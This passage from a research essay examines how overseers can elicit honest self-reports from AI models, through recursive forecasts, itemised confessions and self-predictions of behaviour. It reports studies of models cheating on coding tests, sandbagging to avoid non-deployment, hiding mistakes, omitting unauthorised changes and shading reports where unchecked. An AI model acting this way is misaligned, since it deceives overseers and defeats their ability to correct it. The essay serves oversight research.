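Arun describes the growth as linear under the Brier score and exponential under the log score. For this rare event, the log score still limits the bias far better at the same *b*, because it penalizes raising 2% to 12% about seven times as heavily. A model shading its forecasts to look safe would understate the chance of failure instead. Under the Brier score, a downward bias of only 0.02 would take a 2% chance of failure to zero after two links.

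Doubts about the overseer's promise make this worse. If Requiem thinks there is only a 50% chance that the overseer will score a forecast, its expected penalty halves, and each link adds *b* instead of *b*/2. Scoring only some forecasts should therefore work well for a model whose only motive is its score, and less well for one with another motive.

Some errors don't grow as the chain gets longer. If every copy sincerely believes that A's chances are five points better than they are, every forecast is five points too high. If only the October copy shades its answer, the earlier copies pass the error on without adding to it. But shading grows when each copy expects the next to shade and then adds its own exaggeration.

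An overseer with many completed chains could use this difference to help separate sincere error from shading. With a shared false belief, the monthly forecasts stay level on average, and the error is visible only when they are compared with the outcomes. With shading at every link, the forecasts fall by about a point a month as the outcome approaches. But a steady drift doesn't prove a motive, because He and colleagues found predictable changes of belief in models that had no evident reason to mislead.

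### Whether training removes the bias

Arun replies that training corrects the bias, because a shaded forecast misses the next forecast in the chain by a predictable amount and loses points for it. A longer chain lets the bias grow more but also gives training more chances to correct it. Arun concedes that the result depends on how strong the bias is at the start and how efficiently training works.

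The penalties are small, however. With *b* = 0.02, each of the five forecasts misses its target by 0.01, so the Brier penalty is 0.0001 per forecast and 0.0005 for the whole chain. Comparing the first forecast directly with the outcome would expose the full error of 0.05 and give a penalty of 0.0025, five times as large. The correction must also start at the outcome and work backwards, because training the August forecast to match a biased September forecast preserves the September bias.

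Temporal difference learning, an established way of training AI systems to predict future rewards, also uses later estimates as targets for earlier ones. It moves the present estimate part of the way towards the sum of the next reward and the next estimate. The election example has no reward before the result, so with a step size of 0.1, a September forecast of 64% would move the August forecast from 60% to 60.4%. The method closest to Arun's, from *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019), learns each long-range prediction from a shorter-range one, so no prediction serves as its own target. Temporal difference learning builds the ability to predict, whereas Arun's recursive forecasting aims to give a model that can already predict well a reason to do so. It might therefore work before any training.

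Experiments with temporal difference learning show that errors that look small at each link can add up to a large total error. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which an agent must choose the right one of two actions at each of up to 4,096 positions, and returns to the start after any mistake. One learner took its targets from estimates one step ahead, and another from estimates 64 steps ahead. Both matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner was much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the end, and larger networks or slower learning helped little.

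These errors came from imperfect learning, not a motive, and the chains were far longer than three months of monthly forecasts. The result still weakens Arun's reply for long chains, because training can make every link look accurate while the first forecast remains badly wrong.

Using fewer links reduces the accumulated error. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that looking several steps ahead can reduce this error by a factor of up to the number of steps in each jump. In the Brier example, a one-year forecast could accumulate 52 percentage points of bias with weekly links, compared with 12 with monthly links. The overseer should therefore make each link as long as the model's interest in its reward allows.

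### The nearest evidence from language models

Recursive forecasting is still only a proposal. Arun reports no experiment, and no published test of the full chain appears to exist.

Some evidence suggests that another forecast can be a useful training target. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models to match prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, for up to 512 heavily traded questions. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave forecasts closer to the market prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Levy used actual outcomes as the target, the models learned to answer 50% to everything, probably because single outcomes are noisy feedback. The comparison between the two targets is rough because the outcome experiments used different questions and sources of information, and Levy later wrote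 that a flaw in the training method had weakened those experiments.

Market prices also come from other people, so these experiments can't show whether bias grows when a model predicts itself. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, say that training on market prices instead of outcomes reduces variance but adds bias: a price is less noisy than an outcome, but a model trained on it also learns the market's mistakes.

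An overseer can avoid the chain by using events that have already happened. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model on 1,028 events that took place after its release, and let it search only news published before each forecast date. They scored every forecast directly against the outcome, however far ahead it was made. On 230 new events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible outcomes would score 0.771. Training on several forecast dates for each event worked better than training on one.

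The overseer could use the same set-up to test recursive forecasting quickly. Copies of a model could forecast past events from successive dates, with a small added reward for high answers, and the overseer could measure whether the signed bias of the first forecast grows with the number of links in the chain.

Past events can't fully replace the chain, because they cover only the time since the model's training data ended. The forecast dates in Ye and colleagues' training set spanned seven months. A model like Requiem might also recognise which questions are about the real future, and give its polished, unreliable answers only to those.

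## Confessions that go through a model's obligations one by one

An overseer doesn't need a chain of forecasts to score a model's report on work it has just finished, because the work is already there to check. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to give such reports item by item. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a separate report, called a confession, with three parts:

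1. A list of the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have met.
2. A judgement, with reasons, on whether the answer met each one.
3. A list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

During training, a second model, the judge, scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are all included. This score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. The judge doesn't need to know the right answers, so developers can add confessions to almost any training task.

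The confessing model has the original question, its own answer and its earlier reasoning in its context, unlike a fresh copy in a separate context. This reveals the purpose of every item, so any protection against shading has to come from the reward and the checks.

### A letter with false word counts

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. According to the model's reasoning, exact counts are hard and an approximation will do. The letter has "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In OpenAI's English translation, a sentence labelled 12 has 20 words, though the count in the original may differ. OpenAI paraphrases the confession roughly as follows:

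| Objective | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sport and the chef's first impression | Complied | The letter names tennis and describes it vividly |
| Alternate between 12 and 18 words | Did not comply | The answer labels each sentence, but the first doesn't appear to have 12 words |

Anyone can check the second verdict by counting. A general statement that the letter mostly follows the instructions would have been harder to prove wrong. But the confession describes the miscount as a failed attempt and leaves out the decision to approximate. It also mentions the labels without calling them misleading.

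### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating on tests, breaking instructions or making things up. On average across these evaluations, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, which OpenAI calls false negatives.

The 4.4% is a share of all responses, including those where the model had nothing to confess. An overseer who knows that a model has misbehaved needs the probability that it then confesses, which depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose the false negative rate on a single test is 4.4%. If the model misbehaves in half of its responses, it confesses in 91% of those cases. That share falls to 56% if it misbehaves in 10% of responses, and to 12% if it misbehaves in 5%.

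An average can also hide a test on which confessions often fail. Nine tests with a false negative rate of 1% and one with a rate of 35% would average 4.4%. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a newer version of the training, found that results varied considerably from test to test.

In one experiment, OpenAI did measure how often a model confessed when it had misbehaved. A weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to fool the judge, for example with false labels like those in the chef's letter, so its answers seemed to improve while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied.

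This is the best evidence that a model can learn to confess honestly to a judge it has learned to fool. But OpenAI didn't run a comparison that trained only the main answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the honesty reward. Word counts are also unusually easy to check once someone points to the sentence.

### Why an admission may be easier to check

Barak and colleagues explain the result with an example. A model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a cheat, so cheating gives it a better chance of reward. In the confession, the model could deny cheating and again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But it could also admit to cheating and show how. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, honesty gives the model a better chance of reward.

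The researchers expect the judge to accept most true admissions, because it only has to check the fault the model names. To check a claim of full compliance, the judge would have to look for every possible fault. They add that the model can prove misconduct more easily when it is more blatant and deliberate.

Their example assumes that the model wants only the reward for its confession. The invented figures below add a motive to conceal. A confession earns 1 if the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts a true admission 90% of the time. In the last column, the model also places a value of 1 on keeping its secret, which it does if the judge believes its denial.

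| Chance that the judge believes a false denial | Expected value of admitting | Expected value of denying, with no other motive | Expected value of denying, with a secret worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

If a denial has a 50% chance of being believed, a model does better by denying once its secret is worth more than 0.8. If the chance is 95%, even a model with no secret to protect does better by denying, because the judge is more likely to misunderstand a true admission than to catch a false denial.

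A model that leaves an item out may often have a chance of success as high as 95%. The model writes its own list, much as a debater chooses the steps of its own argument, so it can confess to several small faults and omit the serious one. The judge marks down incomplete lists, but it can only notice that an item is missing if it has thought of that item or found it independently. A checked confession therefore gives the overseer a lower bound on the model's misconduct, just as customers' records gave Ecuador's tax authority a lower bound on a firm's revenue.

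Developers can promise not to penalize a model during training for what it confesses, but after deployment they will want to act on what it admits. A model that cares about staying in use would then have a reason to conceal its violations. Training might prevent this by making honest confession a habit that the model follows without weighing the consequences.

OpenAI's experiments don't settle whether going through obligations one by one stops a model from shading its confession. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its main answer, but OpenAI didn't choose them to give it reasons to shade the confession. Almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. The researchers found no deliberate omissions among the missed confessions from before the training either. The training may have made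 confessions more thorough, but there was little or no shading in them to remove.

### Admitting the failure but not the motive

Barak and colleagues tested confessions before and after training on several kinds of bad behaviour, and had another model sort them into five categories:

- The confession named an objective that the answer failed to meet because of the bad behaviour.
- It admitted the behaviour elsewhere, for example under uncertainties, without saying that it made the answer fail an objective.
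- It discussed the behaviour but was unsure whether it had happened.
- It did not mention the behaviour.
- It denied the behaviour.

When the model had behaved badly, only the first category counted as a good confession. Training made that category more common and reduced the number of confessions that only expressed uncertainty. When the model had behaved well, it rarely reported bad behavior, before or after training.

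Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model is told that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly. Barak and colleagues read the missed confessions and judged most of them borderline. In those cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the cut-off.

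This case is especially important because the model can benefit from a low score. If the form covers only whether each objective was met, the model can truthfully answer "no" without revealing why. An overseer who reads only that the answers were wrong may conclude that the model lacks ability, which is what a sandbagging model would want. To find the motive, the overseer could give the model the same questions without the sentence about deployment and see whether its score rises.

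Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A confession's rigid structure may cause it to miss problems that nobody knew to ask about, while a model's written reasoning can reveal them. They also gave confessions to a monitor, a model that looks for particular features of another model's behaviour. In many of the tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. The monitor did worse with confessions than with the written reasoning in many cases, though confessions helped in some.

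### What the form contributes without the reward

OpenAI introduced the itemised form and the honesty reward together. It compared the trained model with a control model that had no confession training, but both filled in the same form, so the comparison tests only the training. Testing the form would require giving the same reward to a model that answers a single question, such as whether it did anything wrong. No published experiment appears to have done this.

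In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) tested a form without an honesty reward. GPT-5.6 Sol read 100 invented logs of an AI agent's work. In each log, the agent made a narrow query and received the results, then made a broader query whose results never arrived. Each log ended with a question that only the broader query's results could answer.

Rocchia compared four requests. One was the log alone, and another added the sentence "Be honest in your response." The other two asked for an answer followed by a form. The short form had only a list of findings, while the long one also had a section where the model had to list unresolved items or declare that there were none.

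| Request | Answers that left out the missing data, of 100 | Forms that reported the missing data, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 73 | No form |
| Log and "Be honest in your response." | 9 | No form |
| Log and short form | 78 | 6 |
| Log and long form | 70 | 30 |

The model reported the missing data more often with the long form than with the short one, and an earlier run gave almost the same result, 29 against 5. Neither form produced a false alarm when Rocchia used matching logs in which the broader query did return. But the long form was also about nine times as long and had other extra fields, so the section for unresolved matters may not explain the whole difference.

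The long form revealed nothing that the answer had hidden, since all 30 forms that reported the missing data came with answers that also mentioned it. In 70 of the 100 cases, the model declared in the form that nothing was unresolved, which could mislead an overseer more than having no form. The model wrote the answer and the form together, whereas OpenAI's model confesses after it has answered. A form written after the answer might do better.

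The one-sentence instruction about honesty improved the answers more than the long form did. Most of the improvement was partial, though, because the model usually mentioned the problem but still answered from the outdated results.

The model could notice the missing data. When Rocchia asked it directly whether any tool call had left data missing or unreturned, it said yes for all 110 logs that had passed the earlier checks. Asking about a specific problem may therefore work better than giving the model a blank section for anything it thinks is unresolved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a simulation, where a model left an unauthorised change out of its summary and admitted it only when asked specific questions about the work.

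Specific questions can also produce false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured how often 14 models with different implanted quirks confessed, and found that the rate varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the prompt. A control model with no implanted quirk also confessed to a specific, sinister-sounding goal, drawing the details largely from the question. An overseer should therefore put the same questions to models known to be innocent and check admissions as well as denials.

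### Other ways to train self-reports

A small replication of OpenAI's method trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on a similar word-count task. A program counted the words, so the confession reward didn't depend on a fallible judge. Training made the confessions more honest, and they stayed honest when the instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers or said that failed answers would count against the model's score. When the instructions told the model to claim full compliance whether or not it had complied, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the cases where it had failed, and training didn't help.

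The replication also suggests that splitting can reduce honest errors, as it did for students estimating large numbers. When prompted to number every word before reporting, untrained models stopped making most of their false confessions. They had apparently been failing to check their work, not concealing what they knew. This is little evidence that splitting would stop a model that has counted the words from deliberately misreporting the count.

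In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. trained models to admit factual mistakes and then tested whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. In the training conversations, the model gives a wrong answer half the time, then answers truthfully when the user asks about it. After this training, questioning detected hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. This score combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that are correct. The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. The trained models also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of their objectives, compared with none before training.

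The training has a serious side effect: it also teaches the model to give wrong answers. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer. The model trained with the original recipe got 43% of them wrong, and the one trained with their own version got 48% wrong. When they trained on the model's own mistakes instead of supplying wrong answers, the error rate fell to 11%, close to the untrained model's 9%.

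But the honesty then transferred much less well to other situations. In one test, the model was told to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake. Chaurasia and colleagues measured how much more often it confessed to a mistake when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. The difference was 48 percentage points with supplied mistakes and 5 with the model's own, no better than without training. They couldn't explain the gap, and they tested only one model, mostly with a single training run per version.

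*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) separates the reporter from the model that did the work by adding a small set of extra weights, which the overseer switches on only after the model has answered. The same model then reviews its answer as an "honest persona" with these weights active. Dietz and colleagues tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. When asked without the extra weights, the model never admitted it. With them, it flagged 96.6% of the bad responses and correctly passed 95.3% of the good ones. An ordinary version of the model, which had never learned the invented biases, flagged only 46.1% of the bad responses, so the honest persona probably used knowledge that an outside reviewer lacked.

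Each review covered one kind of problem that the overseer named, such as flattery or made-up statistics. The model couldn't drop an item from the list, but the overseer could still overlook one. Dietz and colleagues didn't compare these narrow reviews with a general one, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting either. They also cite Anthropic work in which training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation improved its self-reports too, which suggests that a separate confession may not be essential.

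### What agents disclose when nobody asks

Agents often finish their work with a short report to the user, without being asked for a confession. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often agents disclose such behavior unprompted. They gave 44 model versions the kind of coding task that Ozer and Nti had used, in which one test contradicts the specification. The agents cheated in 1,700 of 2,640 episodes.

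A keyword search found a mention of the contradiction in 18.5% of final reports after cheating and 72.8% after honest work. The search missed many disclosures that used other words. After one of the researchers read a sample of reports, the estimates rose to about 51% after cheating and 83% after honest work. The estimate for cheating is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 65%.

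Even the 51% probably overstates how often the agents confessed. A report counted as a disclosure if it mentioned the conflict between the test and the specification, even if it left out that the agent had written special code to pass the faulty test. Such a report would be true and useful, but the user might still believe the code followed the specification.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each cheated in all 60 episodes, and the keyword search found no disclosures from either. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 episodes but mentioned the conflict in 40 of its 60 reports, so at least 37 of those mentions came from episodes where it had cheated. Claude Opus 5 cheated once and mentioned the conflict in every report. Across all versions, those that cheated more tended to disclose less, so the worst cheaters will often reveal the least to an overseer who relies on volunteered information.

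These tasks could also show what an itemised confession adds, because a program already records whether each agent cheated. After each episode, the overseer could question the agent in three separate copies of the conversation. In one, the agent would say whether it did anything wrong. In another, it would list its objectives and judge whether it met each one. In the third, it would say whether its code treats any test input as a special case. Running all three with and without an honesty reward, and with and without a stated penalty for cheating, would separate the effects of the question's form, the reward and the motive to conceal.

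## Asking models to predict their own behaviour, in general and item by item

A confession covers finished work that an overseer can still inspect. An overseer deciding how to deploy a model also wants to know what it would do in untested situations, and may ask the model to predict this. Blandfort and Pawar, who measured signed bias in models' self-descriptions, compared such predictions with how the same models behaved. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. Their nine evaluations included tests of discrimination, lying under pressure and blackmail.

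### One subject in the sycophancy test

One evaluation tests whether a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, which is a form of sycophancy. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard knowledge test with 57 subjects, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The evaluation uses 20 questions per subject and counts only those the model first answered correctly. If a model gets 16 chemistry questions right and then abandons 4 of those answers, its sycophancy rate for chemistry is 25%.

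The researchers tried several ways of predicting this rate:

- Self-report: they described the exchange and asked the model in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer.
- Generic question: they asked the same about capable AI agents in general.
- Paired comparison: they described two situations, here two subjects, and asked in which the model was more likely to give way.
- Item by item: they showed the model one of the exact questions, along with the user's objection, and asked it to predict its own outcome. They used a separate call for each question and averaged the 20 answers.

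Each method's score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the model's behaviour, and 0 means no relationship. When asked about itself, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject, which scores 0 because any method that predicts the same rate for every subject does. Its item-by-item predictions scored 0.20. Using the other models' average measured rates as the prediction, which doesn't require asking Llama anything, scored 0.37.

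No method could score 1 in practice, because 20 questions measure a model's behaviour only roughly. If a model gives way 30% of the time, its measured rate will often be as low as 20% or as high as 40%. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest score possible with this noise and left out cases where the measurements were too unreliable. Item-by-item self-predictions typically reached about 27% of that maximum.

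### Which questions predict behaviour

The table gives averages over all the evaluations. The signed bias is in percentage points, and a negative figure means the predicted rates were too low.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | −19 |
| Model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | −7 |
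| Model choosing between two situations | 0.22 | Gives no rate |
| Model about itself, item by item | 0.24 | −9 |
| Model about AI agents in general, item by item | 0.28 | −2 |
| Other models about themselves, item by item | 0.35 | −8 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | −1 |

Seeing the exact items improved the predictions. Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour only about as well as the generic question did, as the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. A model's item-by-item answers also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). The researchers conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general, which they may have learned from text about AI assistants.

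The penalty model from the first section assumes that the reporter knows the true figure. If an AI doesn't know its own tendencies, no way of splitting the question will reveal them, and a low answer may be a mistake rather than shading.

Models may predict single responses better than their general behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own outputs did so better than another model given the same prompt. With similar training, Blandfort and Pawar raised Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next response from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model can work out a single response while reading the prompt, whereas its rate across many situations isn't represented in any one pass through the network. If so, an overseer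 should ask even an honest model about single cases and then average the answers.

The frontier models were not clearly better at self-report than the smaller ones. The estimated difference was 0.02, but the data are consistent with anything from −0.12 to 0.17, so frontier models could have a modest advantage.

### Accuracy and flattery

A model's predictions can correlate highly with its behaviour and still be flattering. Suppose a model gives way in 20%, 30% and 40% of cases in three subjects. If it predicts 0%, 10% and 20%, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 20 points too low. If it predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the signed bias is zero, but the order is reversed.

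Low answers alone don't show that a model is flattering itself, because it might predict good behaviour from all AI systems. Asking about AI agents in general helps to separate these explanations. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact items. On a test of knowledge, where a high rate looks good, they gave higher rates for themselves, so the bias is towards answers that look good, not just towards low numbers. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results.

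The flattery may not be deliberate. A model may read "Would you change your answer?" as a question about the right thing to do, and answer 0% to mean "I wouldn't", as a statement of policy. The generic question invites an estimate of how often something happens. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 27% of items had an answer of exactly zero for the model itself and above zero for the generic question, while 3% showed the reverse.

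### Whether specifics reduce the flattery

The fall from 15 points to 9 doesn't establish that specific questions limited shading, though it is what an overseer would expect if they did, since a specific claim is easier to prove wrong than a general one. The item-by-item method replaces one estimate with 20, but it also gives the model much more information. That information could narrow the gap by itself if a model relies on a flattering self-image only when it has little other information. The standard questions also mention no penalty for a wrong prediction, so it isn't clear that the model faced a stricter check.

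The results for each evaluation weaken the case further. The table shows how many percentage points lower the answers about the model itself were than the generic ones.

| Harmful behaviour | From a description | Item by item |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong exam answer that earns more points | 32 | 5 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 17 | 15 |
| Lying under pressure | 14 | 13 |
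| Abandoning a correct answer | 13 | 8 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | 6 | 8 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 6 | 11 |

Nearly all of the fall in the average gap comes from the exam. Across the other five evaluations, weighted equally, the gap is about 11 points whether models answer from a description or item by item. Even on the exam, the models didn't become more candid about themselves, since their self-reports were 2 points too low from a description and 21 points too low item by item. The gap narrowed because the generic answers fell even further, from 31 points too high to 16 points too low.

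Models denied the behaviour more when told how it was measured. When Blandfort and Pawar explained how the exam evaluation worked, including that it counted wrong answers chosen for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average predicted rate fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. If a description labels the behaviour as misconduct, the model can also infer which answer looks good, so an overseer who splits a question should describe the situation without that label.

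### Asking only for a count

A list experiment does the opposite of decomposition. Survey researchers developed it for questions that people don't like to answer openly. One group sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. Another group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of the second group presumably counted the sensitive statement, but nobody had to admit to it individually.

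Decomposition separates the answers so that an overseer can check each one, whereas a list experiment merges them so that the reporter has less to lose by being honest. In the penalty model, a list experiment is meant to reduce the gain from a false answer instead of raising the penalty.

Blandfort and Pawar tried this on the six smaller models and four of the evaluations. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.10). Hiding individual admissions therefore didn't reveal any self-knowledge that direct questions had missed. Promising anonymity didn't help either. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, got informative answers about forbidden tools from only one model.

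Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, got a different result when asking about attitudes. Chupilkin gave models a list of two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, and asked how many they agreed with. Other versions of the list added one of four sensitive statements, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified", and each version was run 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never approved of the sensitive statements when asked directly, but its counts rose when any of the four was added. Gemini 2.0 Flash also showed approval that it hadn't expressed directly, while GPT-5's answers were much the same either way. Adding a false statement about the sun didn't raise any model's count, so the models weren't just reacting to a longer list.

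But Chupilkin's list does little to hide the model's answer. Anyone who knows that two of the basic statements are true can infer from a count of three that the model probably agreed with the fifth. The higher counts may therefore come from the form of the question rather than from any sense that the answer is hidden. Reporting an attitude also differs from predicting behaviour, which requires the model to know how it behaves.

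Blandfort and Pawar caution that their experiments cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. The list experiment could have failed for either reason, because a model that doesn't know its own rate will give an uninformative count, and a model that misreports consistently could do the same.

### Other comparisons of words and conduct

The most general questions can fail because every model gives the same answer. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then put them in workplace scenarios where someone pushed them to break a rule. All three promised to follow policy, but they differed in how often they did so under pressure, so the promises would not have helped an overseer choose between them.

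Asking many specific questions doesn't necessarily solve this. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model 300 questions about typical AI behaviours, such as refusing too readily, and repeated every question 30 times in fresh conversations. The answers were highly consistent, and Contreras combined 100 of the questions into five scores. On average, these scores correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness. For caution it was −0.14, although the human raters agreed more reliably about caution than about any other trait. Combining many answers removed most of the noise, but not the error that all the answers shared.

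The pattern can reverse within a single model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with lower scores for actual behaviour.

Models' stated preferences predict some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which of 72 potential donation recipients they preferred, and separately which ones a user should give to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, but recommending a recipient is very similar to stating a preference, so the recommendations were easy to predict. The models also refused more often to give advice involving recipients they liked less. Their preferences had no detectable effect on complex tasks done on a recipient's behalf, and only small and inconsistent effects on reading questions.

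The measured gap also depends on which answers the overseer allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values 24 models endorsed with the choices they made in dilemmas. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about values, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because only its firm preferences still counted. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. A gap between a model's stated values and its choices can therefore come from forcing it to state preferences it doesn't have.

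### A test for one coding model

An overseer could combine these methods to ask a capable coding model the question from the first section: in how many of 1,000 programming tasks would it take a shortcut? The overseer could split the question by kind of task, because some kinds are easy to measure. The number of tasks of each kind should come from the overseer's own records, so that the model can't affect it. All the figures below are invented, and the true total is again 200.

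| Kind of task | Number of tasks | How the overseer can measure shortcuts | True shortcuts | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 600 | Run tests that the model hasn't seen | 30 | 24 |
| Task with a test that contradicts the specification | 200 | Search for code written only to pass that test | 100 | 60 |
| Long task that needs human review | 150 | Have people review a random sample | 30 | 24 |
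| Task that the model believes nobody will check | 50 | No reliable way | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 200 | 113 |

For the first three kinds, the overseer should use the measurements, which add up to 160, instead of the model's predictions. Comparing the two still helps, because it shows that the predictions were 52 too low, which is a reason to distrust the 5 in the last row, where the overseer can't check. But that row contains only 50 tasks, so the total must be between 160 and 210 whatever the model predicts.

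Measuring the rates accurately takes many runs. With 20 runs, a measured rate of 50% is typically off by about 11 percentage points, or 22 of the 200 tasks in the second row. With 400 runs, it is typically off by 2.5 points, or 5 tasks. A model that recognises the test tasks as tests may also behave better on them, which would make the measured rates too low.

To learn whether splitting affects the model's honesty, the overseer could ask for the prediction in three ways:

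1. Describe the four kinds of task and ask for a single total.
2. Show 20 example tasks of each kind together and ask for a single total.
3. Show each of the same 80 examples to a fresh copy of the model, ask how likely it is to take a shortcut, and have a program calculate the total.

Comparing the first two shows the effect of information, and comparing the last two shows the effect of splitting. Blandfort and Pawar propose something like the second comparison to test whether models have trouble averaging over many cases, but they have not run it.

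The overseer should also vary the motive by telling half the copies that a low total will lead to lighter supervision of the model's later work, and the other half that the total won't affect supervision. It should keep both promises. Since the 1,000 tasks and the supervision during them are the same for both groups, an honest model has no reason to change its prediction.

Suppose that, with the examples shown together, the model predicts 130 when nothing depends on the answer and 90 when a low total helps it. Asked item by item, it predicts 125 and 113 under the same two conditions. The motive lowers the total by 40 when the examples are shown together but by only 12 when the model is asked item by item, so splitting reduces the shading by 28. Even without the motive, both predictions are far below the correct total of 200. That remaining error could come from ignorance, a habit of giving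 flattering answers, or misreporting for some other reason. Asking other copies about capable AI agents in general would help narrow down the cause.

| Pattern of answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The total becomes more accurate when the examples appear, but not when the overseer splits them up | Information helps, but splitting doesn't |
| Answers are equally low about the model and about AI agents in general, whatever the motive | The model misjudges how AI agents behave |
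| Answers are low only about the model itself, whatever the motive | A flattering habit, a statement of policy, or misreporting for a motive that the overseer didn't vary |
| The motive lowers the single total more than the item-by-item total | Splitting limits shading |
| The motive lowers the item-by-item total more | Splitting makes shading worse |
| Predictions are accurate for the measured tasks but very low for the unchecked ones | The model may be shading where it can't be caught, or may really behave better there |

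The last pattern is the hardest to interpret. A model that knows which tasks the overseer can measure could predict those accurately to earn trust, then shade only the last row. Firms in Ecuador did something similar when they moved their misreporting to costs that nobody could verify. The overseer should not reveal which kinds of task it can measure, and should secretly record some tasks that appear to have no review. If the model predicts that it will take shortcuts in 10% of those tasks but takes them in 80%, the overseer has direct evidence about the last row. If the two figures match, the model may be honest or may have noticed the recording.
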